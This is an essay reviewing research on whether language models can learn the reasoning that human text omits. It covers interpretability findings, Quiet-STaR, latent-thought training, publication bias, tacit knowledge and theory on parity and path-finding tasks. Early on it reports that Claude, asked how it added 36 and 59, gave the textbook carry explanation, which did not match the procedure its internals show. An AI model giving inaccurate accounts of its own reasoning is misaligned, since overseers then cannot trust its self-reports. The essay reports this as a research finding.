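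In one of their prompts, Claude had to add 36 and 59. At school, children add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude instead used two sets of features in parallel. One produced a rough estimate that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

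The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

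The model had therefore learned what people say about addition without using their method. This is evidence against the claim that a better predictor must reproduce the writer's thinking. But the method it learned was also useful outside written sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active again when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

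People who write citations normally copy the year instead of calculating it from the volume number. The model learned a regularity in the text and used addition to exploit it. This fits Branwen's expectation that varied text pushes a model toward general procedures, including ones the writers weren't using.

Rhyming poems come closer to testing whether a model learns thinking that the text doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a feature for a different final word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The model had learned to plan this way even though a printed couplet doesn't show that the poet thought of the last word first. It could have learned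 this from predicting poems, but also from written advice about poetry or from later training.

These cases show that such procedures exist in one model, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

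### Training on thoughts that nobody wrote down

If a text gives evidence of the thinking behind it, a model could try to write out that thinking and learn from the result. Writing the thinking first would also give the model more steps to reason before it predicts the text. Yudkowsky points out that a person can spend an hour on a passage, while a model has only a fixed number of steps to predict each token.

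Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, tried this with Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on ordinary web text. After each token, the model generated several short thoughts and predicted the next few tokens with and without them. A small added network decided how much weight to give each prediction. A thought $T$ earned the reward

$$r = \log p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{text so far}, T) - \log \bar{p}(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{text so far})$$

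where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability over all the thoughts tried at that point. The training procedure then made the thoughts that beat the average more likely. It used no questions or answer keys, so the only test of a thought was whether it helped predict what the author wrote next.

The model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The researchers had not trained it on either test. Thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict, and longer thoughts helped more. This is good evidence that training on ordinary text can reward useful reasoning that the text doesn't contain. But the model had to produce a helpful thought before training could reinforce it, so it already had some reasoning ability. Zelikman and colleagues also note that thoughts offer no advantage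 in principle over a perfect predictor. They help real models by breaking a hard prediction into easier steps.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They divided 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a less capable model with 1.1 billion weights, on the pages with these thoughts inserted. They compared it with copies trained on other material for the same number of tokens, 8 billion, and tested all of them on MATH, a set of competition problems.

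| Training material | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| New pages throughout | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the pages, with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The pages with GPT-4o-mini's inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

Training with the inferred thoughts helped more than training on about 16 times as many pages of real text. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the thoughts, had already learned a lot of mathematics, and some of the gain must have come from that. The paraphrases partly control for this because the same model wrote them, and training with the thoughts still gave a score six points higher. The comparison can't show, though, how much of the reasoning came from the pages.

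To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write its own thoughts. They first trained it on a smaller set of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, so that it learned how to write them. For each new passage $x$, it then proposed four thoughts, and the researchers gave each thought $z$ the weight

$$\frac{p_\theta(z, x)}{q_\theta(z \mid x)}$$

The numerator is high if the thought is plausible and makes the passage likely. The denominator is the model's probability of proposing that thought after reading the passage, so dividing by it keeps a thought from being favored just because the model proposes it often. The researchers picked one thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and trained a new model on the selected thoughts. They then repeated the process with the new model.

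Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers trained the models on practice problems before testing. The models also beat one trained on raw text with the same amount of computation, and choosing from more candidate thoughts helped. A model with a little help at the start can therefore get more from text by repeatedly guessing at the reasoning behind it. The experiments used one small model and mostly mathematical pages. Without the practice problems, scores on GSM8K fell over the rounds but stayed above those of the models trained on raw text.

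The method gives a thought more weight the better it explains the passage according to the model's own probabilities, and never compares it with what the author was thinking. If two lines of reasoning explain a passage equally well, the method can't determine which one the author used, just as you can't determine from a list of primes whether trial division or the sieve produced it.

Later methods differ in where they place the thoughts and which model writes them. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it can work without writing out its thoughts. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher model insert thoughts at suitable places in the pretraining text. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proposes using long thoughts only for difficult passages.

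In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 300,000 software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model write out how a team of programmers might have built each one, including the plan, the files they consulted and their reasoning before writing each file. They then improved the reasoning by generating alternatives for each step and keeping an alternative if it made the real code easier to predict. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on data that differed only in a 12% share, which contained either the raw code or the reconstructed work.

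The gains were modest. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the score rose from 34.8% with raw code to 37.2% with the improved reconstructions, a difference of four problems out of 164. The score on MATH rose from 2.2% to 3.8%, while the score on GSM8K fell by one point. On a test of software engineering skills, training on raw code gave a score of 29.0%, compared with 30.1% for the unimproved reconstructions and 29.7% for the improved ones. The improved reconstructions made the code easier to predict, but they were no better than the unimproved ones for teaching those skills overall.

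The reconstructions also differ from real programming because the language model saw the finished project before it wrote the plan, and Zeng and colleagues replaced whatever code it produced with the real file. Every file in these histories therefore first appears in its final form.

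## What written records leave out

Researchers ask language models to invent the reasoning behind a text because people seldom write it down. A chemist who spends a year developing a new reaction, for example, may never publish her failed experiments, and she may leave out a step that any colleague would know to do. She drops many of her ideas within seconds, and she can't write down some of her thinking because she can't observe it. The omission objection relies on all of these gaps, but some are much easier to fill than others.

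Steve Newman, a programmer who helped create what became Google Docs, applies the objection to everyday work in *Process vs. Product*, the 2023 essay with the multiplication example. He says GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. Conan Doyle did explain his method in his autobiography, *Memories and Adventures* (1924), but only in a few sentences, compared with 60 Holmes stories. He started from the key idea, then hid it and emphasized whatever pointed to a different explanation.

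Newman pointed out that writing involves much more than adding the next word. A textbook author may notice that one concept depends on another planned for a later chapter, reorganize the outline, and then change an earlier example to fit. The printed textbook contains only the outcome. Newman said that models are likewise trained on working code but not on the debugging, in which a programmer guesses where a fault lies, tests the guess and often has to guess again. He concluded that developers would have to collect records of the process, or set up trial and error, separately for each important task. Models now debug well, though trial-and-error training may account for that.

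Finished work can also mislead. In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar argues that papers misrepresent how scientists think. A typical paper lists its results without comment and only then discusses whether they mean anything, as if the scientist had collected facts with no expectations. Medawar thinks every experiment starts with a guess about its outcome, and that this guess determines what the scientist looks at and which methods she uses. If he is right, a model that learned about discovery from the form of scientific papers would learn something false. But his complaint is about where hypotheses come from. He considers testing them a strictly logical process and has no objection to the methods section, so a model could still learn from papers how to test an idea.

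### Experiments nobody published

Unpublished experiments are usually hard to count, but an American program called Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences has a list of every study it ran. The program runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass a competitive review. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 of these studies in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. About 60% of those with strong support for their hypotheses were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, in which most or all of the hypotheses failed. The original researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results.

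Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers did not write them up. Among studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the result and publication. They also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish them, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later used smaller and less representative samples and published papers supporting their original hypotheses, which contradicted the results they had abandoned.

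Positive results dominate other fields too. Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 that reported testing a hypothesis, and found that the frequency of positive results grew by over 22%. According to Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, that frequency peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a comparison in psychology, where the share of positive results was 96% in ordinary papers and 44% in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

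Negative results are still reported, however. *A surge of p-values between 0.040 and 0.049 in recent decades* searched abstracts from 1990 to 2014 for p-values just on either side of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Negative results, just above the threshold, became 4.3 times more common, while positive results, just below it, became 13.9 times more common. A model's training data can therefore include more reported failures than it could have in 1990, but they make up a smaller share of it.

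Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of how far this skews the literature, called the null result gap:

$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{reported as a success} \mid \text{published}] - \Pr[\text{true} \mid \text{published}]$$

For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% for the first probability and 36% for the second, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, and it is a rough estimate because a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original hypothesis was false. Chauhan puts the gap at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan also argues that AI systems for research would more than double the distortion as they search the literature, summarize it and judge their own hypotheses. This estimate comes from multiplying 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, which Chauhan chose as plausible guesses without measuring any actual system.

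All of this supports the omission objection less directly than it seems to, because a null result is still a result. If psychologists published every failed experiment, a model would learn that more hypotheses are false and that experiments fail more often than the literature suggests, but not how the psychologists came up with the hypotheses. Chauhan expects the gap to be much smaller in parts of mathematics, the field Benson-Tilsen uses to make his case. Mathematicians hide the false starts that precede their theorems, but the theorems are true.

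Records of failure may matter more for learning when to give up. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a model can't learn how and when to abandon a hypothesis from a literature filtered for success. They cite a 2025 study in which language models working on simulated discoveries could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop an idea. But without a comparison to models trained on more reports of failure, missing data is only one possible cause.

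Bisht and colleagues also give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible and won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. They think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the observation. That may be true, but many crystallographers rejected it too, even though they had plenty of failed experiments of their own to learn from. Today's training data also includes Shechtman's story. Histories of science describe many abandoned theories and often explain what finally made people give them up. However, they mostly cover famous cases, not the ideas that working scientists drop every week.

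### What the failures are worth

Chemists have tested whether failed experiments can help a program make better predictions. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. Many had failed, so nobody had digitized them. The researchers trained a program to predict which combinations of ingredients and conditions would produce crystals of a certain family. In the laboratory, 89% of its recommendations worked, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, ChemistryViews reports.

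This shows that a program can extract something useful from a laboratory's old failures, including some of what its chemists know from experience. It doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the program was compared with chemists and not with one trained only on successes. The program also learned to predict outcomes rather than how Norquist's team decided what to try.

*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without failed reactions. The researchers started with a model that could already predict the products of chemical reactions and tried to improve it on one narrow class. They trained one version only on successful reactions. For the other, they trained a separate classifier to tell 748 failures from the successes, then used its outputs as rewards. The scores below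 are for reactions that neither version was trained on.

| Successful reactions available | Trained on successes only | Also used 748 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, ordinary training did not improve the model, but using the failures did. Adding 198 more successes helped much more than using all 748 failures, and once the model had those successes, the method that used failures did worse than ordinary training. On a second set of reactions, from real laboratory screening, using the failures helped in both conditions, by roughly one to three percentage points. Toniato and colleagues add that a reaction with an unexpected but sensible product is informative, while pairing the ingredients with a random wrong product teaches the model very little.

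So the missing experiments are most valuable where successes are rare, as they often are at the edge of a field. Several people now want these experiments published. Chauhan proposes databases of null results as training material for AI. Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that, after the Haverford study, the team put its reactions online and invited other chemists to add their own failures. Lee argues that scientists used to have a good reason to leave failures unpublished, because finding someone else's failed experiment took longer than repeating it, and that language models have removed this reason by making the search quick.

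Lee doesn't want scientists to publish every failure. A finding of no effect is informative about nature only if the experiment was sound, and a flood of unsorted failures could be worse than none. Lee proposes to test whether models are too optimistic by giving them the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. A second experiment would test whether adding records of related failures improves the forecasts. Lee has not run either experiment, and concedes that a language model might not learn good judgment from the failures that teach it to a senior scientist.

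### Steps too obvious to mention

Even the account of a successful experiment usually leaves out much of what the scientist did. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) measured this for 23 machine learning papers, using 8,921 requirements for reproducing them that experts had already listed. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and only 37.3% of those for writing the code. More than a quarter of the gaps were missing settings, such as the size of the step to take in each round of training.

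Chemistry has similar gaps. According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, reaction databases leave out how chemists purified the ingredients, how they mixed them and how fast they raised the temperature. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid battery materials, where published recipes for some compounds regularly produce impurities that the recipes don't mention. People who work in the field know which recipes these are, but a model trained only on the papers lacks this information.

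Experts leave things out even when they are trying to teach. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared what the surgeons said with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with other surgeons. On average, the three surgeons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do only 13% of the actions.

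However, the surgeons could describe more steps than they did in the lesson. In interviews afterward, they mentioned 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when asked questions designed to draw out missing ones. Much of this knowledge was therefore missing from the lesson because nobody had asked for it. Three surgeons are a small sample, but the finding is plausible because, after thousands of repetitions, people stop noticing the steps that beginners find hardest.

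One text may also include what another omits. Written multiplications often skip the carrying, but thousands of school textbooks explain it. When beginners ask online about steps that experts forget to mention, the answers become part of the training data. Of the 23 papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 15 had public code containing at least some of the missing settings. A step is missing from the training data only if everyone who knows it skips it or explains it in person. That is unlikely for multiplication but quite possible for a recipe that six laboratories use.

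Liu and colleagues tested how much the missing details help an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results. For each of the 15 papers with public code, one agent got the paper and the code, and another got a structured package that also drew on the experts' lists of what a reader would need. The first agent reproduced 57.4% of the results, weighted by difficulty, and the second reproduced 64.4%. The difference is small considering how much the papers leave out, so the first agent must have found many of the details in the code or worked them out. The experiments in the next section address whether models can recover omitted steps in general.

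### Ideas dropped within seconds

Benson-Tilsen is mainly concerned with ideas that people discard because of "little internal heuristics" before they could write them down. Publishing null results would not recover these ideas, because nobody ran an experiment on them.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, tried to capture such ideas by asking people to think aloud as they solved puzzles. In one puzzle from their *Human Problem Solving* (1972), each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and

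> DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. One student took about 20 minutes to find it and said roughly 2,000 words while working, including wrong guesses and the contradictions that ruled them out. Someone who reads only the solution sees 18 digits and none of this reasoning. Even the 2,000 words are incomplete, because at that rate the student could say at most a word or two about an idea that lasted one second.

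A discarded idea may leave no trace in the finished text, just as a list of primes doesn't show whether someone found them by trial division or the sieve.

Two students, Ann and Ben, are learning to solve integrals. Ann always tries substitution first, sees within five seconds whether it will work, and otherwise uses integration by parts. Ben knows only integration by parts. Asked for the integral of $xe^x$, both write the same solution by parts. Ann's solution doesn't show that she tried substitution first, so a model could read a million such answers without learning that she did.

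The difference shows on other problems, such as the integral of $2x\cos(x^2)$. Ann substitutes $u = x^2$ and has the answer in two lines, while Ben gets stuck. An idea that someone drops on one problem can therefore appear in their solution to another, where it works. With enough varied problems, a model can learn which method suits which problem, and it may then not need Ann's habit of trying substitution first.

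This doesn't help with an idea that has never worked. If mathematicians have tried some approach to an open problem a thousand times and dropped it each time, the approach may appear nowhere in print. A model's training data then doesn't show whether mathematicians have rejected the approach or never thought of it. The reason for rejecting it, which might help a mathematician find a better approach, is also missing. Occasionally an author writes that "one might hope" to use a simpler argument and explains why it fails. But authors do this for the failures that readers are likely to repeat, and they usually devote a sentence to an attempt that took them a month.

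A model can also make its own failed attempts during trial-and-error training, and it may not need anyone else's. If so, AI developers would need more computing power to make up for the missing ideas, but nothing would be permanently out of reach. This would not support the hypothesis, though, which requires the procedures to be in human text.

### Thinking that people cannot observe

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but can't say how. Bisht and colleagues apply this to laboratories, where an experienced researcher can see that a result is too clean or that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain why. They conclude that nobody could publish this knowledge or train a model on it.

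Programs can learn a rule from examples even if nobody has written it down. Nobody ever wrote down the rule for recognizing faces, but programs now do it very well because they learned from millions of photographs labeled with people's names. Language models learned grammar in the same way. In both cases the data pairs what a person responded to with the response, such as a photograph with a name or the start of a sentence with the rest of it.

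Tacit knowledge is missing from text mainly where people don't record the occasions on which they use it, as is often the case with laboratory judgment. A researcher looks at a curve, decides that it has the wrong shape and repeats the measurement. Her paper shows only the second curve and leaves out her reaction to the first, so a model has no examples of her judgment to learn from. If the laboratory kept every curve with a note of what the researcher did next, a model might learn her judgment without anyone having to explain it.

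People can also be wrong about their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

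Another case they discuss, closer to discovery, is a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Many of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said that the moving cord had given them the idea.

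Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain their own behavior often give a reason that merely sounds plausible. If so, a model trained on written accounts of thinking could learn a popular theory of thinking instead of how people actually think. Claude's textbook explanation of how it had added two numbers is an example. But the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are much more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain afterward why they did something. If they are right, records made during the work, like the student's 2,000 words, are more reliable than memoirs.

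George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov, the three exceptions Benson-Tilsen names, mostly wrote afterward. Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) tells students to look for a related problem, try a simpler version or work backward from the goal. Hadamard asked other mathematicians and scientists how they worked. Albert Einstein told him that words seemed to play no part in his thinking and that he had to search for them later. Gromov has written essays about how a mind might learn without instruction.

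Henri Poincaré, William Thurston and Terence Tao have also written about how they do mathematics, but adding them to the list of exceptions wouldn't do much to answer the objection. Pólya's advice is good, and every large model has surely been trained on it many times, but it doesn't explain how he noticed which related problem would help. Einstein's answer suggests that some of the work was done without words. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen says that writing out the inner workings of mathematical thought would take at least "a centuries-long intellectual project".

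That would be decisive if a model had to learn from descriptions, but grammar and face recognition show that it doesn't.

### Records that keep the process

Some writers do record their mistakes. In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Johannes Kepler describes working through at least 70 rounds of calculation to fit a circular orbit to Mars. He gave up the circle because an error of 8 minutes of arc remained, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He then tried an oval before arriving at the ellipse. But in 1988 the historian William Donahue showed that Kepler had calculated some of the book's supporting figures from the finished theory while presenting them as independent evidence for it.

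Mathematicians have sometimes recorded a discovery as it happened, which makes the record harder to tidy up. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, in what became the first Polymath project. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 comments. They were supposed to share ideas before working them out, so the comments include many suggestions that someone else soon showed to be wrong. The comments are freely available online, but there are only a few records like this, and they leave out ideas that the participants didn't think were worth typing.

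Programmers record far more of their trial and error. A version history stores earlier versions of a program, including code later removed. In bug reports, people describe a fault, suggest causes and report which ones tests ruled out. On question-and-answer forums, they post code that doesn't work, and others explain why. *The Pile*, a collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included 32 gigabytes (about 4% of the total) from Stack Exchange, a network of such forums. The developers of StarCoder, a 2023 coding model, trained it on bug reports and version histories as well as finished code. Newman was therefore wrong to say that models never see debugging, though he was right that there is far more finished code.

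These records also vary in detail. A version history may show that a programmer replaced one method with another, with only "fix" as the reason. A bug report covers hours or days of work but omits the guesses people made and dropped along the way. Laboratory notebooks would fill some of the gaps in science, but most are still in the laboratory, as Norquist's was before his team digitized it, and no model has been trained on them.

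Newman describes an early attempt to collect more detail, in which Google trained a tool on the sequence of edits its programmers made while writing code. When the researchers gave it an empty file and had it repeatedly predict the next edit, it first built a simple working program and then added features one at a time, changing earlier parts as needed. A model can therefore learn an order of work that the finished file doesn't show. But as *Process vs. Product* points out, the edits don't show programmers running the code, reading their notes or stopping for five minutes to think.

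Although full histories can hold a capable model back, they can also help it find useful ideas sooner and avoid repeating failures. Liu and colleagues gave AI agents five open-ended research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. One agent got a written account of an existing solution, much like a published paper. The other also got a record of what earlier AI agents had tried and why it had failed. The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it found a key idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours. On another, the agent without the record tried an approach that failed, then tried it again five and a half hours later.

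By the end, though, the agent with the record was ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, the agent without it came up with a way of compressing the data that no earlier attempt had used, while the agent with it stuck to a design recommended in the record. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with an older model, the record helped on both. Their explanation is that a weaker model needs the list of ideas and a stronger one can be held back by it. Five tasks are too few to be sure, and the agents read these records while working, so the result is weak evidence about what a model would gain from training on them.

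### Paying for the process

AI companies have begun to collect some of what public text lacks. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta would record the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its American employees to train its AI models.

The companies would have little reason to do this if they could get the same skills just as cheaply from text they already had. That is some evidence for the omission objection, but the gaps are fairly ordinary. Banks keep their spreadsheets confidential, so public text lacks many of the finished spreadsheets as well as the steps taken to make them. Keystrokes record actions such as choosing an item from a menu, which people find too obvious to write about. Neither is a good example of the algorithmic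 ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence requires, and a company might pay for both even if its models had already learned from text how to reason.

Scientific research may soon produce such records without anyone paying for them. Liu and colleagues point out that when researchers work with AI agents, the computer can save the conversations in which they give instructions, reject suggestions and abandon plans. They built a program that extracts decisions and dead ends from these conversations, so researchers don't have to write anything extra. This would capture many failed attempts that scientists would otherwise leave unrecorded, but it would still miss ideas they rejected without typing them.

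## Whether a procedure can be learned from results without the steps

If a model could learn a procedure from finished results, it would matter much less that people omit the intermediate steps from what they write. Researchers can test this on small artificial tasks, where they know the procedure and control what the training examples show. They train one model on questions with answers and another on the same questions with the intermediate steps included. For a few tasks, they can also prove how the two models must differ.

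### Odd or even

The best-studied task asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a property that computer scientists call parity. In the version behind the main proofs, only some positions count, and nobody tells the learner which ones. Suppose the strings have eight digits and positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 count. A training example with the answer alone looks like this:

> 10110010: odd

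The four counted positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so there are three ones. The learner never sees these steps and has to work out from many such examples which positions are counted.

Gradient descent works by small improvements, but here an almost perfect guess is worthless. A learner that has found positions 1, 3 and 4 is right whenever digit 6 is a 0 and wrong whenever it is a 1. That makes it right half the time, no better than a coin. The same holds for every wrong set of positions. If $A$ is the true set and $B$ is any other, then over all strings $x$ of $n$ digits

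$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} (-1)^{\sum_{i \in A} x_i}\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in B} x_i} = 0$$

Each factor is 1 if its set contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. The average is zero because the two sets give the same answer for exactly half of the strings. The learner's errors therefore don't show which guesses are close. With eight digits, it could try all 70 sets of four positions, but with 32 digits, 16 of which count, there are about 600 million sets.

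Now add running totals, writing 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

> 10110010: 1, 0, 1, 1: odd

The first total always equals digit 1, and no other digit matches it more than half the time, so the learner can find position 1 by checking eight candidates. The next total depends only on the previous one and a single new digit, so there are again only a handful of candidates. A learner that has found three of the four positions now gets three totals right. For 32 digits, this takes at most 16 × 32 = 512 checks.

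The answers alone contain enough information to recover the procedure, but gradient descent has great trouble extracting it. Each answer gives an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a program for solving simultaneous equations could find the 16 positions from about 40 examples.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that, with the steps, the number of training updates a network needs grows as a power of the string's length. Without them, the network does little better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially. Their steps form a tree instead of running totals: they record whether the sum of each pair of counted digits is odd or even, then combine those results in pairs. In both formats, each step depends on only two earlier symbols, which makes it easy to learn.

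They also trained a transformer on the task. With 32 digits and no steps, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but with the steps it learned the task easily.

Wies and colleagues then extended the proof to every function that a program can compute in a reasonable time. A network can learn any of them if the training examples include the results of the program's intermediate operations. If standard cryptography is secure, there are some of these functions that no efficient method, whether gradient descent or something better, can learn from the answers alone.

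Ordinary text does not meet the assumptions of these proofs. They assume that every training example shows all the steps, correctly and in the same order, and that the learner is tested on more examples of the same kind. The positive result applies to a very wide network of an older type, in which training changes only one group of weights. The negative result for parity applies to gradient descent that uses the whole distribution of examples at every update. Wies and colleagues note that gradient descent on individual examples can learn parity with specially chosen starting weights.

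### Learning any program from its steps

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even an extremely simple learner can learn a procedure if it is given enough of the intermediate steps. A linear predictor scores each possible next token by adding up fixed weights for the tokens so far, then picks the token with the highest score. It can't compute in one step whether exactly one of two binary digits, $x$ and $y$, is a 1, because no choice of weights gives the right answer in all four cases. But it can first write down $a$, which is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and then compute $x + y - 2a$, which is 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

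Any program that finishes in a reasonable time can be broken into small weighted sums like these. Malach proved that for every such program there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate the program. He concluded that if some computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data.

The proof gets its dataset by running the target program and recording the intermediate results, so anyone who could make the dataset that way would already have the program. The theorem resembles the hypothesis but supports it only if human text happens to record the steps of general intelligence, which the omission objection denies.

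Malach's analysis of skipped steps is more useful. He defines a task's "length complexity" as the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs, and shows that a shorter record can make learning much harder. If each written step in a parity problem combines five digits instead of two, there are fewer steps, but the learner has to find all five digits at once. A string of 100 digits has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. So a learner can fill small gaps with a moderate amount of computation, but the amount rises steeply as the gaps get wider. The tiny transformer that failed at multiplication without running totals faced a gap of this kind.

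Malach also trained a simple network on four-digit multiplication with every step written out. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. The network had no attention layers, which let a transformer look back selectively at earlier tokens, so the written steps must account for much of its success.

### Correct steps in the wrong order

Training examples can show every step of an answer and still not teach a model how to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a graph shaped like a star. In one version, five arms lead out from a central point, and each arm has four more points. Every point has a random number as its label, for example:

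> 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 90
>
> 17 → 5 → 71 → 33 → 26
>
> 17 → 88 → 14 → 2 → 57
>
> 17 → 39 → 60 → 95 → 11
>
> 17 → 74 → 21 → 50 → 6

The model gets the arms as a shuffled list of connections, such as 14 → 2 and 17 → 5, along with the center and the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. If the goal is 57, the answer is 17, 88, 14, 2, 57. The easy way to find it is to work backward, because only one connection leads into 57, only one leads into 2, and so on.

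During training, the model is given the correct earlier numbers when it predicts each new one. To predict 14, it only has to find the connection that starts at 88 and copy the number at the other end. It can predict 2 and 57 the same way, without using the goal. Only the choice of 88 requires working backward from the goal. Once the model has learned to copy, 88 is the only number it has left to learn from. Tracing part of the way back earns no credit because, as with parity, an almost correct procedure does no better than guessing.

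Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such examples. When given a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time. When they had to choose the first step themselves on new graphs, they picked an arm at random and were right about one time in five, even though they had learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. With two arms they got about half the paths right, and with ten arms about a tenth.

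Two changes to the training fixed the problem for at least some models. The first was writing the path from the goal back to the center, which made every step a simple lookup. The second was hiding the earlier numbers during training, so the model had to predict the whole path at once and could not use the trick.

| Training on the five-arm graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
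| Path from the center outward | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path from the goal back | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Earlier numbers hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

GPT-2 Large had already been trained on ordinary text. The other two models started from random weights and could not fit even the training examples when the earlier numbers were hidden.

Later work found the same failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a model learns the parts of the path and found that accuracy on the first step never rose above chance. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reported chance-level performance on stars of several sizes.

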